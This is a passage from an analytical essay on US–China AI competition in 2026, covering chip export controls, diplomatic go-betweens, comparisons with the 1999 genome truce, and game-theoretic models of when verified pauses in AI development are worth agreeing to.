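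Each government has also suspected that warnings about AI were a trick. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. As long as each side thinks restraint is the other's tactic, an offer by one to slow down will make the other more suspicious.

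The opposing view is that falling behind is the greater danger. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Amodei wants a slower pace but also warns against letting China become the dominant AI power.

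This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, because if China carried on, the same dangerous systems might still arrive and the American government would have less say over them. It is a weaker argument against a joint slowdown that both sides could verify. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, that the race might set off a war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build.

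Rendall and colleagues think war could come from a government's fear that a rival's AI will soon find hidden submarines or stop incoming missiles, making nuclear deterrence useless. James Fearon, whose theory of bargaining helped to explain the genome truce, doubts this because he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government might strike early in a crisis even if its fear was mistaken.

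These views conflict over American policy on computer chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Domino Theory reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks this kind of strategy makes safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

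Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, which raises safety in Armstrong's model, but they may also increase enmity, which lowers it. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two effects cancel and safety stays at 0.4. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A longer lead also reduces the danger only if American companies use it to be careful.

### Brokers, agendas and shared prestige

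The two governments have a go-between. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, asked Chinese officials and experts for their views on American proposals before the September talks, according to Chen. Microsoft has unusually close ties with Beijing, so Mundie, like Ari Patrinos, knows both sides well. He can find out early what each side would reject, which nobody did before the genome talks of December 1999.

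But Patrinos only had to bring together two men who could carry out their agreement by themselves. An American president who promised to slow AI down would need the cooperation of companies, and perhaps of Congress. Xi has more control over Chinese companies, but he would still have to convince his own military and security officials that the Americans were keeping the agreement.

Private talks have helped here too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials were discussing guardrails in September while Trump publicly rejected them. Because the talks were private, they could start without Trump having to defend a change of policy. But a limit on AI development could not stay private for long, because thousands of engineers would have to follow it.

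MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a small agenda, with technical experts exchanging good practice on cyber threats, unreliable AI and the misuse of AI to make weapons. They would leave out export controls, open models and Chinese access to American ones. Collins and Venter reached their truce in a similar way, by setting aside the issue of control of the data. Mallaby's proposal is closer to the failed talks of December 1999, because it ties safety to the issue on which the two sides disagree most. The genome case suggests that the smaller agenda is more likely to produce an agreement, though it would not change the pace of AI development.

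The two governments can share prestige fairly easily. Each country hosts two of their presidents' four meetings in 2026, and each government can announce the same dialogue using its own name for the technology. But unlike the public genome scientists, who mainly wanted credit, Washington and Beijing also want military and economic power, and neither can offer the other enough prestige to make up for losing that power.

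### Checking a rival's promises

The genome truce needed little verification because its main promises concerned public events. But a government that agreed to limit AI development would need to know what was happening inside its rival's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often unreliable. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were training a stronger model or serving customers. A developer can also make progress without many chips of its own by using the output of another company's model, which a chip count would not reveal. Kratsios, for example, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using the output of Anthropic's Fable to help make its K3 model.

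The earlier example shows roughly how much verification could achieve. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, a joint pause is worth 50 to each state and racing alone is worth 44, so neither has a reason to cheat. But a state that pauses while its rival secretly races expects −4, compared with 12.5 if it had raced too, so it should pause only if it thinks the chance of secret racing is below about 27 per cent. If the loss would be 500, it should pause unless it thinks that chance is above 85 per cent. Inspections matter most when governments consider the danger serious but not overwhelming.

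The models differ on whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer. In Armstrong's model, teams that know how close their rivals are take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond when a rival speeds up. The second assumption fits the United States and China better. But without an agreement, each government might use what it learned from inspections to decide when to speed up, so inspections are safest as part of a deal to slow down.

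Some proposals would use threats, rather than a higher authority, to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh mention two groups that have outlined how the fear of sabotage, or even of attacks on data centres, might make both countries comply. Each government would also need good information about the other's data centres, because it could otherwise attack one that was obeying the rules.

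The agreement Bessent described would be especially hard to check. From outside, a missile launched by a machine looks the same as one launched by a person, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would count as human involvement.
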